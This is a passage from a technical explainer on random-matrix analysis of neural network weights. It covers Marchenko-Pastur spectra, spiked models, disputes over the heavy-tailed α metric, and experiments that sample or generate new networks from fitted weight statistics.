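In the example, Q is 4, so 1/√Q is 0.5 and the edges are 0.5² = 0.25 and 1.5² = 2.25. A square matrix gives a wider interval, from 0 to 4. With a hundred neurons per input, the interval is only 0.81 to 1.21.

The law holds for weights drawn from Gaussian, uniform and many other distributions, because only the variance of the entries matters as long as very large values are rare. A spectrum that matches the law therefore cannot show that the weights are Gaussian.

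The largest eigenvalue of a finite random matrix fluctuates slightly around the upper edge. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, give a formula for the scale of these fluctuations, which is about 0.02 in the example. An eigenvalue of 2.3 would be borderline, and one of 2.5 would be clearly above the edge.

For a trained matrix, σ² is harder to choose. The overall variance of the weights includes whatever training added, so using it places the edge too far out. Martin and Mahoney adjusted σ by eye until the curve fitted the bulk of the spectrum. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, fitted both σ and the upper edge, which gives the curve one more free parameter than the law has. With either method, the number of eigenvalues outside the bulk depends partly on the fit.

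### Spikes

Now suppose that the neurons' weights have a larger variance ℓ along one direction and a variance of 1 along all others. The statistician Iain Johnstone introduced this spiked covariance model in 2001. If ℓ is greater than 1 + 1/√Q, one eigenvalue separates from the bulk and settles near

ℓ + (1/Q) · ℓ/(ℓ − 1)

If ℓ is below the threshold, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the bulk. The table gives the limits for large matrices with Q = 4, where the threshold is 1.5.

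| True variance in the special direction | Largest eigenvalue | Squared cosine between its eigenvector and the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 5.31 | 0.93 |

A true variance of 3 produces an eigenvalue of about 3.4, because chance variation in the sample adds to the real effect. A true variance of 1.2 has no visible effect on the largest eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector is unrelated to the special direction. More neurons lower the threshold. Averaging the aligned covariances of ten networks, as in the rainbow procedure, is like having 10,240 neurons and lowers the threshold from 1.5 to 1.16.

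A layer can learn something useful and still have a spectrum that looks random. Thamm and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on CIFAR-10 under settings that kept its weights close to their starting values. After training, the second layer's spectrum still followed the Marchenko-Pastur law almost exactly, but restoring that layer's initial weights lowered test accuracy from 50.4 to 42.3 percent. The learned part became visible only when they subtracted the initial weights from the trained ones. The largest singular values of the difference had clearly non-random singular vectors.

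Spikes can also appear without any correlation between weights. If the weights in one input's column have a true variance of 3 and the rest have a variance of 1, the spectrum has a spike near 3.4 even though all the weights are independent. Before attributing a spike to correlations, a researcher should balance the rows and columns and check whether the spike remains.

LeNet5, a 1990s image network that Martin and Mahoney retrained on handwritten digits, gives a clear example of a spiked spectrum. Most of the 500 eigenvalues of its first fully connected layer followed a Marchenko-Pastur curve with an edge near 3.5. A few lay just beyond the edge, and several isolated ones ranged from about 5 to 25.

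### The heavy-tail programme

AlexNet, which won a major image recognition contest in 2012, had quite different spectra. Martin and Mahoney found no edge in the spectrum of its first fully connected layer, since the density fell gradually from the bulk out to eigenvalues of about 30. No Marchenko-Pastur curve fitted the second layer, even when they adjusted both σ and Q. They found similar shapes in nearly all the larger networks they examined and sorted the spectra into six types, which they call phases of training.

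| Phase | Spectrum |
|---|---|
| Random-like | Follows the Marchenko-Pastur law |
| Bleeding-out | Some eigenvalues lie just beyond the edge |
| Bulk+spikes | Several eigenvalues stand well apart from an intact bulk |
| Bulk-decay | The edge disappears and the bulk runs into a tail |
| Heavy-tailed | The large eigenvalues fall off roughly as a power law |
| Rank-collapse | A few eigenvalues dominate and most of the others are near zero |

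Martin and Mahoney moved a small version of AlexNet through the first five phases by reducing the number of images per training step from 500 to 2, and its test accuracy rose along the way. They produced the sixth phase with an extreme penalty on large weights. They think training itself restrains a network much as an explicit penalty would, and that later phases correspond to stronger restraint. A cutoff in eigenvalue size separates signal from noise in the spiked phase, but they argue that no such cutoff exists in the heavy-tailed phase because training has created correlations at every scale.

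The mathematical model for this last phase is a random matrix with heavy-tailed entries. If the chance that a weight exceeds x in size falls as x^(−μ), with μ below 2, a few enormous weights dominate the matrix, and the largest eigenvalues are roughly the squares of those weights. The chance of an eigenvalue above λ then falls as λ^(−μ/2), and the density falls as λ^(−α) with

α = 1 + μ/2

Martin and Mahoney use random matrices with heavy-tailed entries as a stand-in for strongly correlated matrices, because they expect the two kinds to have similar spectra. They do not claim that the trained weights are individually heavy-tailed.

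To fit α, they use a standard method for power laws. It takes each eigenvalue in turn as a possible cut-off, λ_min, and discards everything below it. For the n eigenvalues that remain, the maximum likelihood estimate is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min)

For each candidate cut-off, the method fits a power law with exponent α to the eigenvalues at or above it and measures the KS distance between the eigenvalues and the fit. It keeps the cut-off with the smallest distance. For example, take the eigenvalues 2, 3, 5 and 12 with a cut-off of 2. Dividing each eigenvalue by the cut-off and summing the logarithms gives 3.11, so α is 1 + 4/3.11, or about 2.3. Moving the cut-off to 3 raises α to 2.6. Rescaling a whole layer multiplies every eigenvalue by the same constant, which does not affect α.

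Martin and Mahoney fitted 106 layers from image and language models. More than 80 percent had an α between 2 and 4, and nearly all the others were below 6. The rule that well-trained layers have an α of about 2 to 6 comes from these fits. Under this rule, a lower α suggests overfitting and a higher one suggests too little training.

Estimates in the upper part of that range are less reliable. Martin and Mahoney state that the fit works well only for exponents between about 1.5 and 3.5, and in their simulations it gave no reliable results once μ exceeded 4. The lower limit is also approximate, since their table includes layers from three VGG image networks with an α just below it, at 1.95 to 1.98.

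### Is the tail a power law?

Thamm and colleagues analysed AlexNet, VGG and small networks of their own. They found instead that most of each weight matrix's spectrum is random and that what the network has learned is mainly in the largest singular values.

Thamm and colleagues measured the gaps between neighbouring singular values. Very small gaps are rare in a random matrix, but would be the most common kind if the singular values were unrelated numbers. After rescaling the gaps to an average of 1, they found that these followed the random-matrix prediction, (πs/2) exp(−πs²/4) for a gap of size s, in every trained layer they tested. Most singular vectors also had Gaussian entries, as expected in a random matrix, but those belonging to the largest singular values did not. In a network whose weights had moved especially far during training, the vectors belonging to the smallest singular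 values deviated as well.

This is good evidence that the bulk resembles noise, but weaker evidence that it contains nothing useful. Noise with a learned covariance generally has the same spacings as white noise. Thamm and colleagues also point out that a network trained to imitate a network with random weights could learn its task perfectly and still have weights that look entirely random.

To test whether a power law fits the tail at all, they generated 2,500 artificial samples from each fitted power law and checked how often a sample fitted worse than the real eigenvalues did. They also compared the power law with a truncated version, in which an exponential factor cuts off the largest values. Together, these checks rejected the power law in six of eight layers.

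The exponents that Thamm and colleagues fitted for the six fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG19 agree with Martin and Mahoney's to two decimal places. Martin and Mahoney compared the power law with other families and found that it, or its truncated version, always fitted best. Thamm and colleagues tested whether the power law fitted well enough to be plausible, and it failed for four of the six layers. Both results can be right, since the best-fitting family can still be a poor description of the data. Sample size also matters, as it did for histograms of weights. The four layers that failed were those with 4,096 eigenvalues, though the KS distances that Martin and Mahoney report for them are below 0.06. The two that passed had 1,000 eigenvalues or fewer.

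The learned part of the spectrum may also have the exponential decay that Guth and colleagues found in their scattering networks. They saw this decay by plotting the eigenvalues in order of size, and argue that earlier studies missed it because a density plot hides it.

If eigenvalues decay exponentially with rank, so that the eigenvalue of rank r is A exp(−r/r₀), then r₀ ln(A/λ) eigenvalues are larger than λ, and their density is r₀/λ. On logarithmic axes, this density is a straight line that stops at A, so it looks like a power law with an exponent of 1. The fitted values of α are mostly above 2, but those fits may include part of the bulk, which falls more steeply. The two shapes are easier to tell apart when the eigenvalues are plotted by rank. With a power law of α = 3, eigenvalues fall as 1/√r, and the 30th is a little under a fifth of the first. With exponential decay and r₀ = 10,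 the 30th is about an eighteenth of the first.

Guth and colleagues also tested where the departure from the Marchenko-Pastur law comes from. They whitened each trained weight matrix by multiplying it by the inverse square root of its learned covariance. If a layer is white noise coloured by a covariance, this should leave only the noise. Whitening a matrix with its own measured covariance would make every eigenvalue exactly 1 and the test uninformative, so they used a covariance averaged over 50 aligned networks. After whitening, 2, 4 and 8 percent of the eigenvalues in layers 2, 4 and 6 lay outside the Marchenko-Pastur range. In layer 6, over 25 percent had been outside it before whitening.

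Guth and colleagues conclude that correlations, rather than the power laws that Martin and Mahoney proposed, cause most of the departure from a random matrix's spectrum. Martin and Mahoney also attribute heavy tails to correlations, so the two groups differ on whether those correlations are confined to a limited number of directions, with ordinary noise in the rest, or extend over all scales. The evidence favours the first view for scattering networks on CIFAR-10, but is less clear for other networks. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, Guth and colleagues again saw exponential decay, but the Marchenko-Pastur part was almost absent. The growing share of outliers in deeper layers also suggests that a covariance explains less there.

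### What likelihood-ratio tests can show

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, compared the power law with four alternative distributions in two image models and three language models, the largest with about a billion weights. For each layer, they fitted the power law and each alternative to the eigenvalues above the cut-off and calculated which made the data more probable. They called a result inconclusive if the difference could easily have arisen by chance (a p-value above 0.05). The table totals their counts across all 345 layers. The paper prints one entry for the image network ResNet34 as 17, but it must be 14 for its row to add up.

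| Rival family | Power law favoured | Rival favoured | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 34 | 9 | 302 |
| Lognormal | 0 | 20 | 325 |
| Truncated power law | 0 | 50 | 295 |
| Stretched exponential | 3 | 23 | 319 |

The power law rarely fit better than the alternative, and when it did, the alternative was nearly always the exponential, which has a light tail. It never fit better than the lognormal. It also never fit better than the truncated power law, but that result means little, because the truncated family includes the ordinary power law as a special case and can never fit worse.

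Most of the tests could not distinguish between the families, which is unsurprising because a tail contains so few eigenvalues. The largest of n draws from a power law is typically about n^(1/(α−1)) times the cut-off, or about 7 times the cut-off for 50 eigenvalues and an α of 3. A lognormal curve and a power law have nearly the same shape over such a narrow range, so telling them apart would take many more eigenvalues. A good-looking fit to a single layer is therefore very weak evidence for a power law, though the inconclusive tests are not evidence against one.

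To get more data, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 copies of a small network on handwritten digits and pooled the eigenvalues of each layer. This gave 51,200 eigenvalues for each of five layers and 1,000 for the last. The lognormal, the truncated power law and the stretched exponential each fit better than the power law in all six layers, with p-values of 0.002 or less. Pooling can distort a distribution's shape when the matrices differ in scale, but these networks shared one training recipe, so the distortion is probably small. The result is convincing for this network, but it is unknown whether the power law would also fit the tails of large language models worse than these alternatives, because nobody has a hundred copies of such a model to pool.

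Mason-Williams and colleagues think the poor fit weakens the statistical basis of α. It does undermine any theory that needs an exact power law. But a fitted slope can still usefully summarize how slowly the large eigenvalues fall off, and Thamm and colleagues accept α as a heuristic for this purpose. This use doesn't establish whether α also predicts a model's quality.

### Heavy tails without heavy-tailed entries

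Trained weight matrices can have heavy-tailed spectra even though the weights themselves are mostly close to Gaussian. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, therefore reject independent heavy-tailed weights as the cause. They also doubt that heavy-tailed data fully explains the spectra, because different architectures trained on the same data should then have similar exponents, and they do not. The paper's explanation starts from the repulsion between eigenvalues.

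A small symmetric matrix [[a, b], [b, c]] shows where repulsion comes from. The gap between its eigenvalues is

√((a − c)² + 4b²)

The gap closes only if a equals c and b is zero. Both conditions are rarely met at once, so eigenvalues are seldom close together. If the matrix has to be diagonal, b is always zero, and the gap closes whenever a equals c. The repulsion disappears because the eigenvectors can only point along the axes. In general, the more structure restricts the eigenvectors of a matrix, the less its eigenvalues repel each other.

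The High-Temperature Marchenko-Pastur model turns this into a formula. It gives N eigenvalues a joint probability density proportional to

Πᵢ exp(−V(λᵢ)) · Π_{i<j} |λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/N)

The first product sets how probable each eigenvalue would be on its own. The second makes closely spaced pairs improbable, and κ controls how strongly. An unrestricted symmetric matrix has an exponent of 1 for every pair, so its κ is N. As κ goes to infinity, the model reproduces the Marchenko-Pastur law, in which mutual repulsion holds the eigenvalues in a compact bulk with a sharp edge. When κ is small, the eigenvalues behave more like independent draws, so the bulk loses its sharp edge and some eigenvalues lie far from the rest. The name comes from physics, where heat makes the positions of particles that repel each other more independent in the same way.

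Hodgkinson and colleagues calculated which κ best matches several kinds of structure. Their formulas give these values for a 1,000-by-1,000 symmetric matrix made of 10-by-10 blocks.

| Structure | κ |
|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0 |
| Blocks on the diagonal that all share the same eigenvectors | 0.1 |
| Unrelated symmetric blocks on the diagonal | 9 |
| Eigenvectors built from one 10-by-10 and one 100-by-100 matrix | 10.1 |
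| No restriction | 1,000 |

The fourth kind of structure, called Kronecker-like, is the most relevant because other researchers have proposed it for matrices that describe a network's activations and gradients.

A weight matrix can have a heavy-tailed spectrum without any single weight being large, so heavy-tailed spectra are compatible with the nearly Gaussian weight histograms of large language models. Each weight is a sum with one term per singular value. Each term is the singular value multiplied by one entry from each of its two singular vectors. If the singular vectors are spread over many coordinates and no single term dominates, the sum of hundreds of small positive and negative terms is close to Gaussian, even when the singular values vary enormously.

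For weight matrices, the model predicts a power law with an exponential cut-off rather than a pure power law. This agrees with the likelihood-ratio tests, in which the truncated power law won more often than any other rival. Hodgkinson and colleagues also fitted the model to a small AlexNet trained with different batch sizes. For the first phases, they used an infinite κ, with a non-trivial covariance to produce the spikes. As the tails became heavier, they used κ values of 5.5, 1.9 and 0.001. The fitted curves follow the measured spectra well. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) fits a version with more parameters to the final layers of the image network ResNet50 and the language model Pythia-12B.

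These fits support the overall shape, but they are modest evidence for the mechanism behind it because the curve is flexible. The derivation for weight matrices covers only a final layer fitted to the features below it, and κ is estimated from the spectrum, not from a separate measurement of how restricted the eigenvectors are.

The spacings between eigenvalues are a bigger problem for the model. With a κ of around 5 and 4,096 eigenvalues, the exponent κ/N is about 0.001, so neighbouring eigenvalues should hardly repel each other. Thamm and colleagues measured this repulsion on a scale from 0, meaning none, to 1, meaning the full strength of unrestricted random matrices. They found 0.96, 0.95 and 0.83 for the three fully connected layers of AlexNet, which Martin and Mahoney describe as heavy-tailed. The model may still describe the overall density of eigenvalues in these layers, but it does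 not match their spacings. The rainbow model avoids this problem because a random matrix coloured by a covariance keeps its full repulsion.

### Reading a reported α

A published α is hard to interpret without the cut-off used in the fit. In the last layer of VGG19, Thamm and colleagues found a slope matching an α of about 2 among the moderately large eigenvalues, and a steeper slope matching about 3 among the largest. The automatic fit gave 2.07, but a different cut-off could have given a figure nearly one unit higher for the same matrix. Plotting the estimate against the cut-off shows this dependence, since a true power law would give a flat stretch.

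The number of eigenvalues above the cut-off limits how precisely α can be estimated. The standard error of α is roughly (α − 1)/√n, or 0.28 for an α of 3 and 50 eigenvalues, not counting the uncertainty in the cut-off. A common rule of thumb is to use at least 50 eigenvalues. In the 100 small networks of Mason-Williams and colleagues, the last layer falls below this minimum because it has only ten. Its α averaged 3.8, but the standard error they report implies a standard deviation of about 8 between networks. The standard deviation was at most 0.4 in the other layers, which have 512 eigenvalues each.

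A paper that treats α as the exponent of a real power law should also report tests of whether a power law fits at all and whether a lognormal or truncated power law fits better. Without these tests, α is best read as an average slope over a stated range.

Finally, the fitting procedure gives an α for any matrix, including an untrained, purely random one whose spectrum has no tail. Mason-Williams and colleagues fitted 10,000 random initialisations of a 512-by-512 layer, and a small but noticeable share had an α between 2 and 6. An α of 4 therefore shows an effect of training only if the same layer, fitted in the same way, had a clearly different α at step 0. Shuffling the entries of the trained matrix and refitting gives a second reference. If α hardly changes, the tail comes from a few very large weights and not from how training arranged the weights.

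## Testing the description by sampling new networks from it

If a statistical description captures what a network learned in training, a new network with weights sampled from that description should perform about as well as the trained one. This is a harder test than matching a histogram or a spectrum, because two weight matrices can have the same histogram and spectrum and still compute different functions.

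Stricter versions of the test measure the new network's accuracy immediately, or after retraining only its last layer. Looser versions use the sampled weights as a starting point, train all of them, and check whether training goes faster or ends at a higher accuracy. Sensible layer scales alone can make training easier, so success in a looser version doesn't show that the description contains what the trained network learned.

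### A network sampled layer by layer

Guth and colleagues carried out the strict version with the Gaussian rainbow model, which describes each layer by its weight covariance alone. They trained a scattering network with seven hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and estimated every covariance from that single network. They sampled the new network's hidden layers one at a time, starting with the first. Before sampling each later layer, they ran the training images through both networks and rotated the layer's covariance to fit the activations of the layers already sampled. For the final layer, which turns activations into class scores, they either rotated the trained classifier in the same way or trained a new one.

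| Network, at the greatest width tested | Accuracy on test images | Errors per 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 92% | 8 |
| Sampled, with the trained classifier rotated to fit | 85% | 15 |
| Sampled, with a retrained classifier | 89% | 11 |

Random guessing would give 10 percent accuracy. No hidden neuron in the sampled networks has the same weights as a trained neuron, so most of what the trained networks learned must lie in the population of neurons rather than in particular neurons. Even the first layer could be replaced with sampled weights, although its trained weights are visibly non-Gaussian. A poor fit to the weight histogram therefore does not always matter for what the network computes.

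The sampled network with the rotated classifier still makes nearly twice as many errors as the trained one. If the trained network were a draw from the model, a second draw with its own retrained classifier should do about as well. The remaining gap of three percentage points therefore roughly measures what the Gaussian description leaves out, plus any error from estimating the covariances on one network.

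### What enters through the alignment

This procedure takes more information from the trained network than the covariances. At every layer, it also fits a rotation to the trained network's activations. A rotation of 512 channels has 130,816 free parameters, nearly as many as the 131,328 independent entries of a covariance of the same size. The classifier is either a rotated copy of the trained one or is trained anew on labelled images.

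In theory the rotations add nothing, because in an infinitely wide network the covariances already determine the activations up to a rotation. At practical widths, the rotations could carry some information from the trained network into the sampled one. The amount is limited because a rotation preserves the lengths of the activation vectors and the angles between them. If a sampled layer gives nearly the same activations to a cat and a dog, no rotation can separate them. Guth and colleagues computed the rotations on the training images and measured accuracy on the test images, so overfitting does not explain the accuracy.

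A direct check would be to repeat the procedure with every covariance replaced by the identity matrix, keeping the alignment and the classifier. If accuracy stayed high, the learned covariances could not be responsible for it. Guth and colleagues instead compare their sampled networks with kernel methods. Both networks score higher on CIFAR-10 than most methods based on unlearned convolutional kernels, which score below 83 percent.

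Guth and colleagues also cite two stronger kernels, which weaken the comparison. Shankar and colleagues reached 90 percent in 2020 with an untrained kernel that corresponds to an infinitely wide convolutional network, and Thiry and colleagues matched that in 2021 with a kernel that depends on the data. Reaching 85 or 89 percent on CIFAR-10 therefore does not require learned covariances. The sampling result shows that the covariances preserve most of this network's performance, but it would be more convincing on a task where no unlearned method comes close.

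### Where a single Gaussian fails

The narrower the networks, the worse the sampled ones perform compared with the trained ones. Guth and colleagues take this as a sign that the weights of narrow networks are less Gaussian. They connect the model's failure on ImageNet to earlier findings that some neurons in ImageNet networks, like the spatial filters of ordinary convolutional networks, specialise in recognisable things.

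A covariance cannot represent specialists. Suppose, for example, that half of a layer's neurons respond only to the first of two inputs, with weights (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and the other half only to the second, with weights (0, 1) or (0, −1). The covariance is [[½,0],[0,½]]. Neurons sampled from a Gaussian with this covariance have weights such as (0.6, −0.5), and almost all of them respond to both inputs.

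Guth and colleagues suggest fixing this with a mixture of Gaussians. The model would first assign each neuron to a group, then draw its weights from that group's Gaussian. In the example, two groups with covariances [[1,0],[0,0]] and [[0,0],[0,1]] would restore the specialists. Dubreuil and colleagues used such mixtures in 2022 for linear recurrent networks, but Guth and colleagues leave testing them on image networks to future work. A mixture would also make the description longer, because each group needs its own covariance.

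### Shuffled weights

Shuffling a layer's weights is the most direct test of the distribution of its individual entries. It leaves the histogram unchanged, so a failure cannot be due to fitting the wrong family of curves. In experiments by Frankle and colleagues (2020), shuffling erased the advantage that the first 500 or 2,000 training steps had given the network for later training.

Shuffling only within each convolutional filter did slightly less harm, but it also changed the weights less, typically by 0.092 compared with 0.143 for a shuffle across the whole layer. To test whether the size of the change explained the harm, Frankle and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights instead. Weights from step 500 lost their advantage at a noise level somewhere between half and one standard deviation of the initial weights. Weights from step 2,000 withstood noise of one standard deviation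 and kept part of their advantage at two.

Noise of the right size therefore reproduces much of the damage, but some results don't fit this account. Frankle and colleagues also combined the signs of the weights at one training step with their magnitudes at another. Networks with the magnitudes from step 500 and the initial signs trained better than networks with the signs from step 500 and the initial magnitudes, though neither did as well as networks with the complete weights from step 500. Across all these combinations, changes of similar size led to quite different accuracies, so which property of the weights a change destroys also matters.

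### Starting from the statistics of a trained network

A year earlier, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, had found a benefit from much cruder statistics. They studied the common practice of training a network on ImageNet and then continuing on medical images. For comparison, they also started the medical training from independent Gaussian weights with the same mean and variance as each layer's ImageNet weights. This removes every learned feature and keeps only the scale of each layer.

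Training converged considerably faster than from a standard initialisation, both on retinal photographs and on most of the chest X-ray tasks, though the effect was weaker in smaller networks. Final performance changed much less, as the ResNet-50 results on the retinal photographs show. Performance here is the AUC, the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one.

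| Starting weights | 10,000 training images | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random | 93.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |
| Random, with ImageNet means and variances | 94.4% | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| ImageNet weights | 94.8% | 95.7% | 96.0% |

With 10,000 images, the two numbers per layer provided about three quarters of the gain from the real weights. With 100,000 images, the real weights gave almost no gain.

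Raghu and colleagues also tried shuffling the ImageNet weights and drawing new weights from their full histogram. Networks that started from either set converged about as fast as those that started from the Gaussian weights. The histogram's exact shape therefore had no noticeable effect beyond that of its mean and variance. The researchers suggest that any further speed-up would have to come from correlations between weights.

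Their first-layer experiment supports this suggestion. They filled the first layer with Gabor filters, striped patterns that fade towards the edges, generated from a formula, and started the rest of the network from standard random weights. The network then trained as well as one whose first layer came from a network trained on ImageNet. For that layer, a short description with the right spatial structure could replace the learned weights as a starting point.

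*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on five medical datasets and with more architectures, including the vision transformer DeiT-S. The table shows some of the results after full training, averaged over five runs. The score is recall for skin lesions and AUC for the other tasks.

| Network and task | Standard random | Layer statistics | ImageNet weights |
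|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S, skin lesions | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 |
| DeiT-S, chest X-rays | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 |
| ResNet50, skin lesions | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 |
| ResNet50, tissue slides | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

For the vision transformer, the statistics provided an eighth of the gain on skin lesions and none on chest X-rays. Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that Raghu and colleagues had found a special case. When convolutional networks learn from a large dataset that does not look much like ImageNet, they say, the statistics account for most of the small gain. Their own results support this only for ResNet50 on tissue slides. On chest X-rays, both of their convolutional networks did slightly worse with the statistics than with standard random weights.

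### What one number can do

The most favourable result for simple statistics comes from a language model. Wu, Li and Liang (*Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, 2022) trained T5-Small, a transformer with 60 million weights, on an artificial task called Set, which involves copying a sequence of symbols without the repeats, so that "a a c b a b" becomes "a c b". They then computed the mean and standard deviation of each weight matrix and other parameter array, drew new weights from Gaussians with the same means and standard deviations, and fine-tuned the resulting model on six practical tasks.

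On average, the new weights gave 39 percent of the benefit of ordinary pretraining on text, while the complete weights from the Set task gave 65 percent. The table shows results for two of the tasks: summarising news articles, scored by word overlap with a reference summary, and translating requests into formal queries, scored by the percentage exactly right.

| Starting weights | Summaries | Queries |
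|---|---|---|
| Standard random | 18.9 | 38.6 |
| One scale for all the weights in the model | 26.1 | 38.7 |
| One scale for each array | 29.5 | 66.5 |
| Mean and standard deviation of each array | 29.8 | 66.6 |
| Complete weights from the Set task | 32.8 | 71.7 |
| Complete weights from pretraining on text | 35.8 | 81.0 |

The means were unnecessary, but each array had to have its own scale. Wu and colleagues traced much of the effect to a small group of parameters that multiply the activations just before each attention layer. Changing only their starting value, from the usual 1.0 to 0.2, raised the summary score from 18.9 to 28.2 and the query score from 38.6 to 56.4.

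A single number cannot contain much knowledge of English or query languages, so the gain in final scores must come mostly from easier training. With fewer than 20,000 training examples for each task, a model that learned faster probably also reached a better final score. This is consistent with the results of Raghu and colleagues, where the advantage of borrowed statistics shrank as the training data grew. T5's standard initialisation may also have been unusually easy to improve on.

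The benefit does not carry over to every model. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) measured the scales and singular values of each type of matrix in eleven pretrained GPT-2-style models, then imposed these patterns on the initial weights of a new model and pretrained it. Copying the relative scales lowered accuracy on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers grammatical sentences. Also copying the shape of the singular values gave the worst results on several measures of perplexity. Matching the absolute scales more closely reduced the deficit, but the model still performed worse than one with the standard initialisation.

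Reusing the pretrained weights remained competitive, even though they came from a model with a different language and tokenizer. Scales and singular values did not capture what made those weights useful. The singular vectors, which are the directions in which a matrix stretches its input, are an obvious candidate, and a rainbow covariance preserves half of them.

### Strict tests on transformers

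As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the full rainbow test, in which every layer is drawn from a fitted covariance and aligned before the next is drawn, to a transformer. The test is harder to apply there because each transformer block adds its output to a running total that all later blocks use. A newly sampled block would produce its output in rotated coordinates, and adding it to an unrotated total would scramble the sum.

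Two experiments from March 2026 come closer, because they replace weights in a working language model and measure the damage without retraining. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) first replaces every weight in one layer with one of 32 shared values, then replaces those 32 values with random draws from a Gaussian with the layer's mean and variance.

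| Increase in perplexity | Llama-Instruct | A pre-compressed model | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New values in random order | 7% | 70% | 60% |
| New values in the original order | 1 to 3% | 1 to 3% | 1 to 3% |

When the order of the weights is preserved, so that the most positive weights stay the most positive, the exact values hardly matter, at least in the middle layer tested here. This agrees with the finding that a histogram's precise shape contributes little. It doesn't show that the histogram alone describes the network well, because the experiment also keeps a record of which of the 32 groups each weight belongs to, which takes five bits per weight.

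*Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) replaced weights with the predictions of a linear regression, which involves no random draws. The predictions accounted for about 91 percent of the variance in the gate matrices and 82 percent in the query matrices. Replacing one layer raised perplexity by 16 percent, to 26, and replacing nine or more raised it above 100,000. The paper attributes this failure to small errors that grow from layer to layer until attention goes to the wrong tokens. A description can therefore capture most of the variance in every matrix and still produce a network that doesn't work. The rainbow procedure reduces this risk by fitting each new layer to the activations that the earlier sampled layers produce.

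### Generators that learn to produce weights

Some methods can sample working networks without a simple formula for the weights. *TRADI* (2019) is an early example that stays close to a single trained network. Franchi, Bursuc and colleagues followed every weight through training and estimated a separate mean and variance for each, which makes the description longer than the network itself. They then drew about 20 networks from these distributions and used the disagreement between them to judge how uncertain a prediction was.

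Later methods train a second neural network on a large collection of trained ones. Schürholt, Giró-i-Nieto and colleagues (*Hyper-Representations as Generative Models*, 2022) used collections of 1,000 small image networks that differed only in their random seeds. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learned to compress a complete set of weights into a short code and reconstruct the weights from it. They then sampled new codes and decoded them into new networks.

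At first, the decoded networks did little better than guessing. The training objective counted errors equally for all weights, so the autoencoder reconstructed layers with large weights well, but in layers with small weights the decoded weights collapsed towards their mean. Dividing each layer's error by that layer's variance solved the problem. Networks sampled by the better methods then clearly beat guessing on handwritten digits without further training, but they were still less accurate than trained networks.

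Newer generators have closed this gap. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) gradually transforms random noise into the weights of complete ResNet-18 networks and vision transformers. These perform as well as the networks in its training collection, with no fine-tuning. *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) extends the approach to language models. Its generator samples a compressed code and decodes it into the weights of a GPT-2 model, which then predicts text from five domains. The generator takes the desired mix of training data as input, and the resulting models change smoothly as this mix changes.

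High accuracy in the generated networks is weak evidence that a generator has learned how trained weights are distributed, because a generator that had only memorized its training examples would also produce accurate networks. Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined four representative methods in *Generative Modeling of Weights* and found that they mostly produced copies of the training checkpoints or, at best, simple blends of them. The generators were no better at producing networks that were both new and accurate than adding noise to existing weights or averaging several networks.

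The Gaussian rainbow model cannot copy its hidden weights in this way, because it draws them from fresh noise and stores only a covariance for each layer. A researcher can also inspect that covariance to see which directions have large eigenvalues and how many there are. A learned generator is itself defined by millions of weights, which would also need a description.

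## Tracking the description during training

To study how training produced the weights, a researcher fits the same description to a series of checkpoints from one run and tracks how the fitted numbers change. Sampling new networks doesn't show this, because it tests a description of a finished network.

### Choosing checkpoints and coordinates

Checkpoints should be closest together early in training, when much of the change happens. If the step number doubles from each checkpoint to the next, 18 checkpoints cover steps 1 to 131,072. A coarser schedule can miss early changes. In Ding's transformer runs, the first checkpoint after initialisation came at step 800, and by then every scale field had already formed.

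Checkpoints from the middle of a run can also show changes that the first and last checkpoints miss. In Pythia-70m, Ding found that the fitted scale λ of the attention output matrices started at 0.013, peaked near step 10,000, and then fell by 46 percent to 0.019 while the learning rate decayed. Between the first and last checkpoints, λ rose by 43 percent, much less than it had risen by its peak.

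Within one run, row i of a matrix belongs to the same neuron at every checkpoint, so the rows need no alignment. But if a researcher recomputes the principal directions at each checkpoint and sorts them by eigenvalue, two directions can swap ranks. The curve for the third-largest eigenvalue, for example, then switches from one direction to another. Projecting every checkpoint onto one fixed set of axes, usually the principal directions of the final weights, avoids this.

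Choosing the axes from the trained weights can create an apparent effect of training. Suppose training only replaced a square matrix of random numbers with an independent one, both with variance 1. Along the leading axis of the new matrix, the new weights would have a variance close to 4, the upper Marchenko-Pastur edge, while the old weights would have a variance of about 1, so the weights would seem to have doubled in size along that axis. Estimating the axes from several aligned networks reduces this problem.

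Each curve also needs an initial value with an error bar. *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks* calculated both in advance and saved its small networks after each of 50 passes through the data. For a large model, the initial value usually comes from a single step-0 checkpoint, which does not show how much that value varies between runs.

### Stretching and turning

Guth and colleagues followed the weights of their seven-layer scattering network through training on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they took the principal directions of the final weight covariance and projected every neuron's weights onto them at each moment. In a layer of 512 neurons, direction r gives a list u_r(t) of 512 numbers, one per neuron. They then split the change in this list into two parts:

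a_r(t) = ‖u_r(t)‖ / ‖u_r(0)‖

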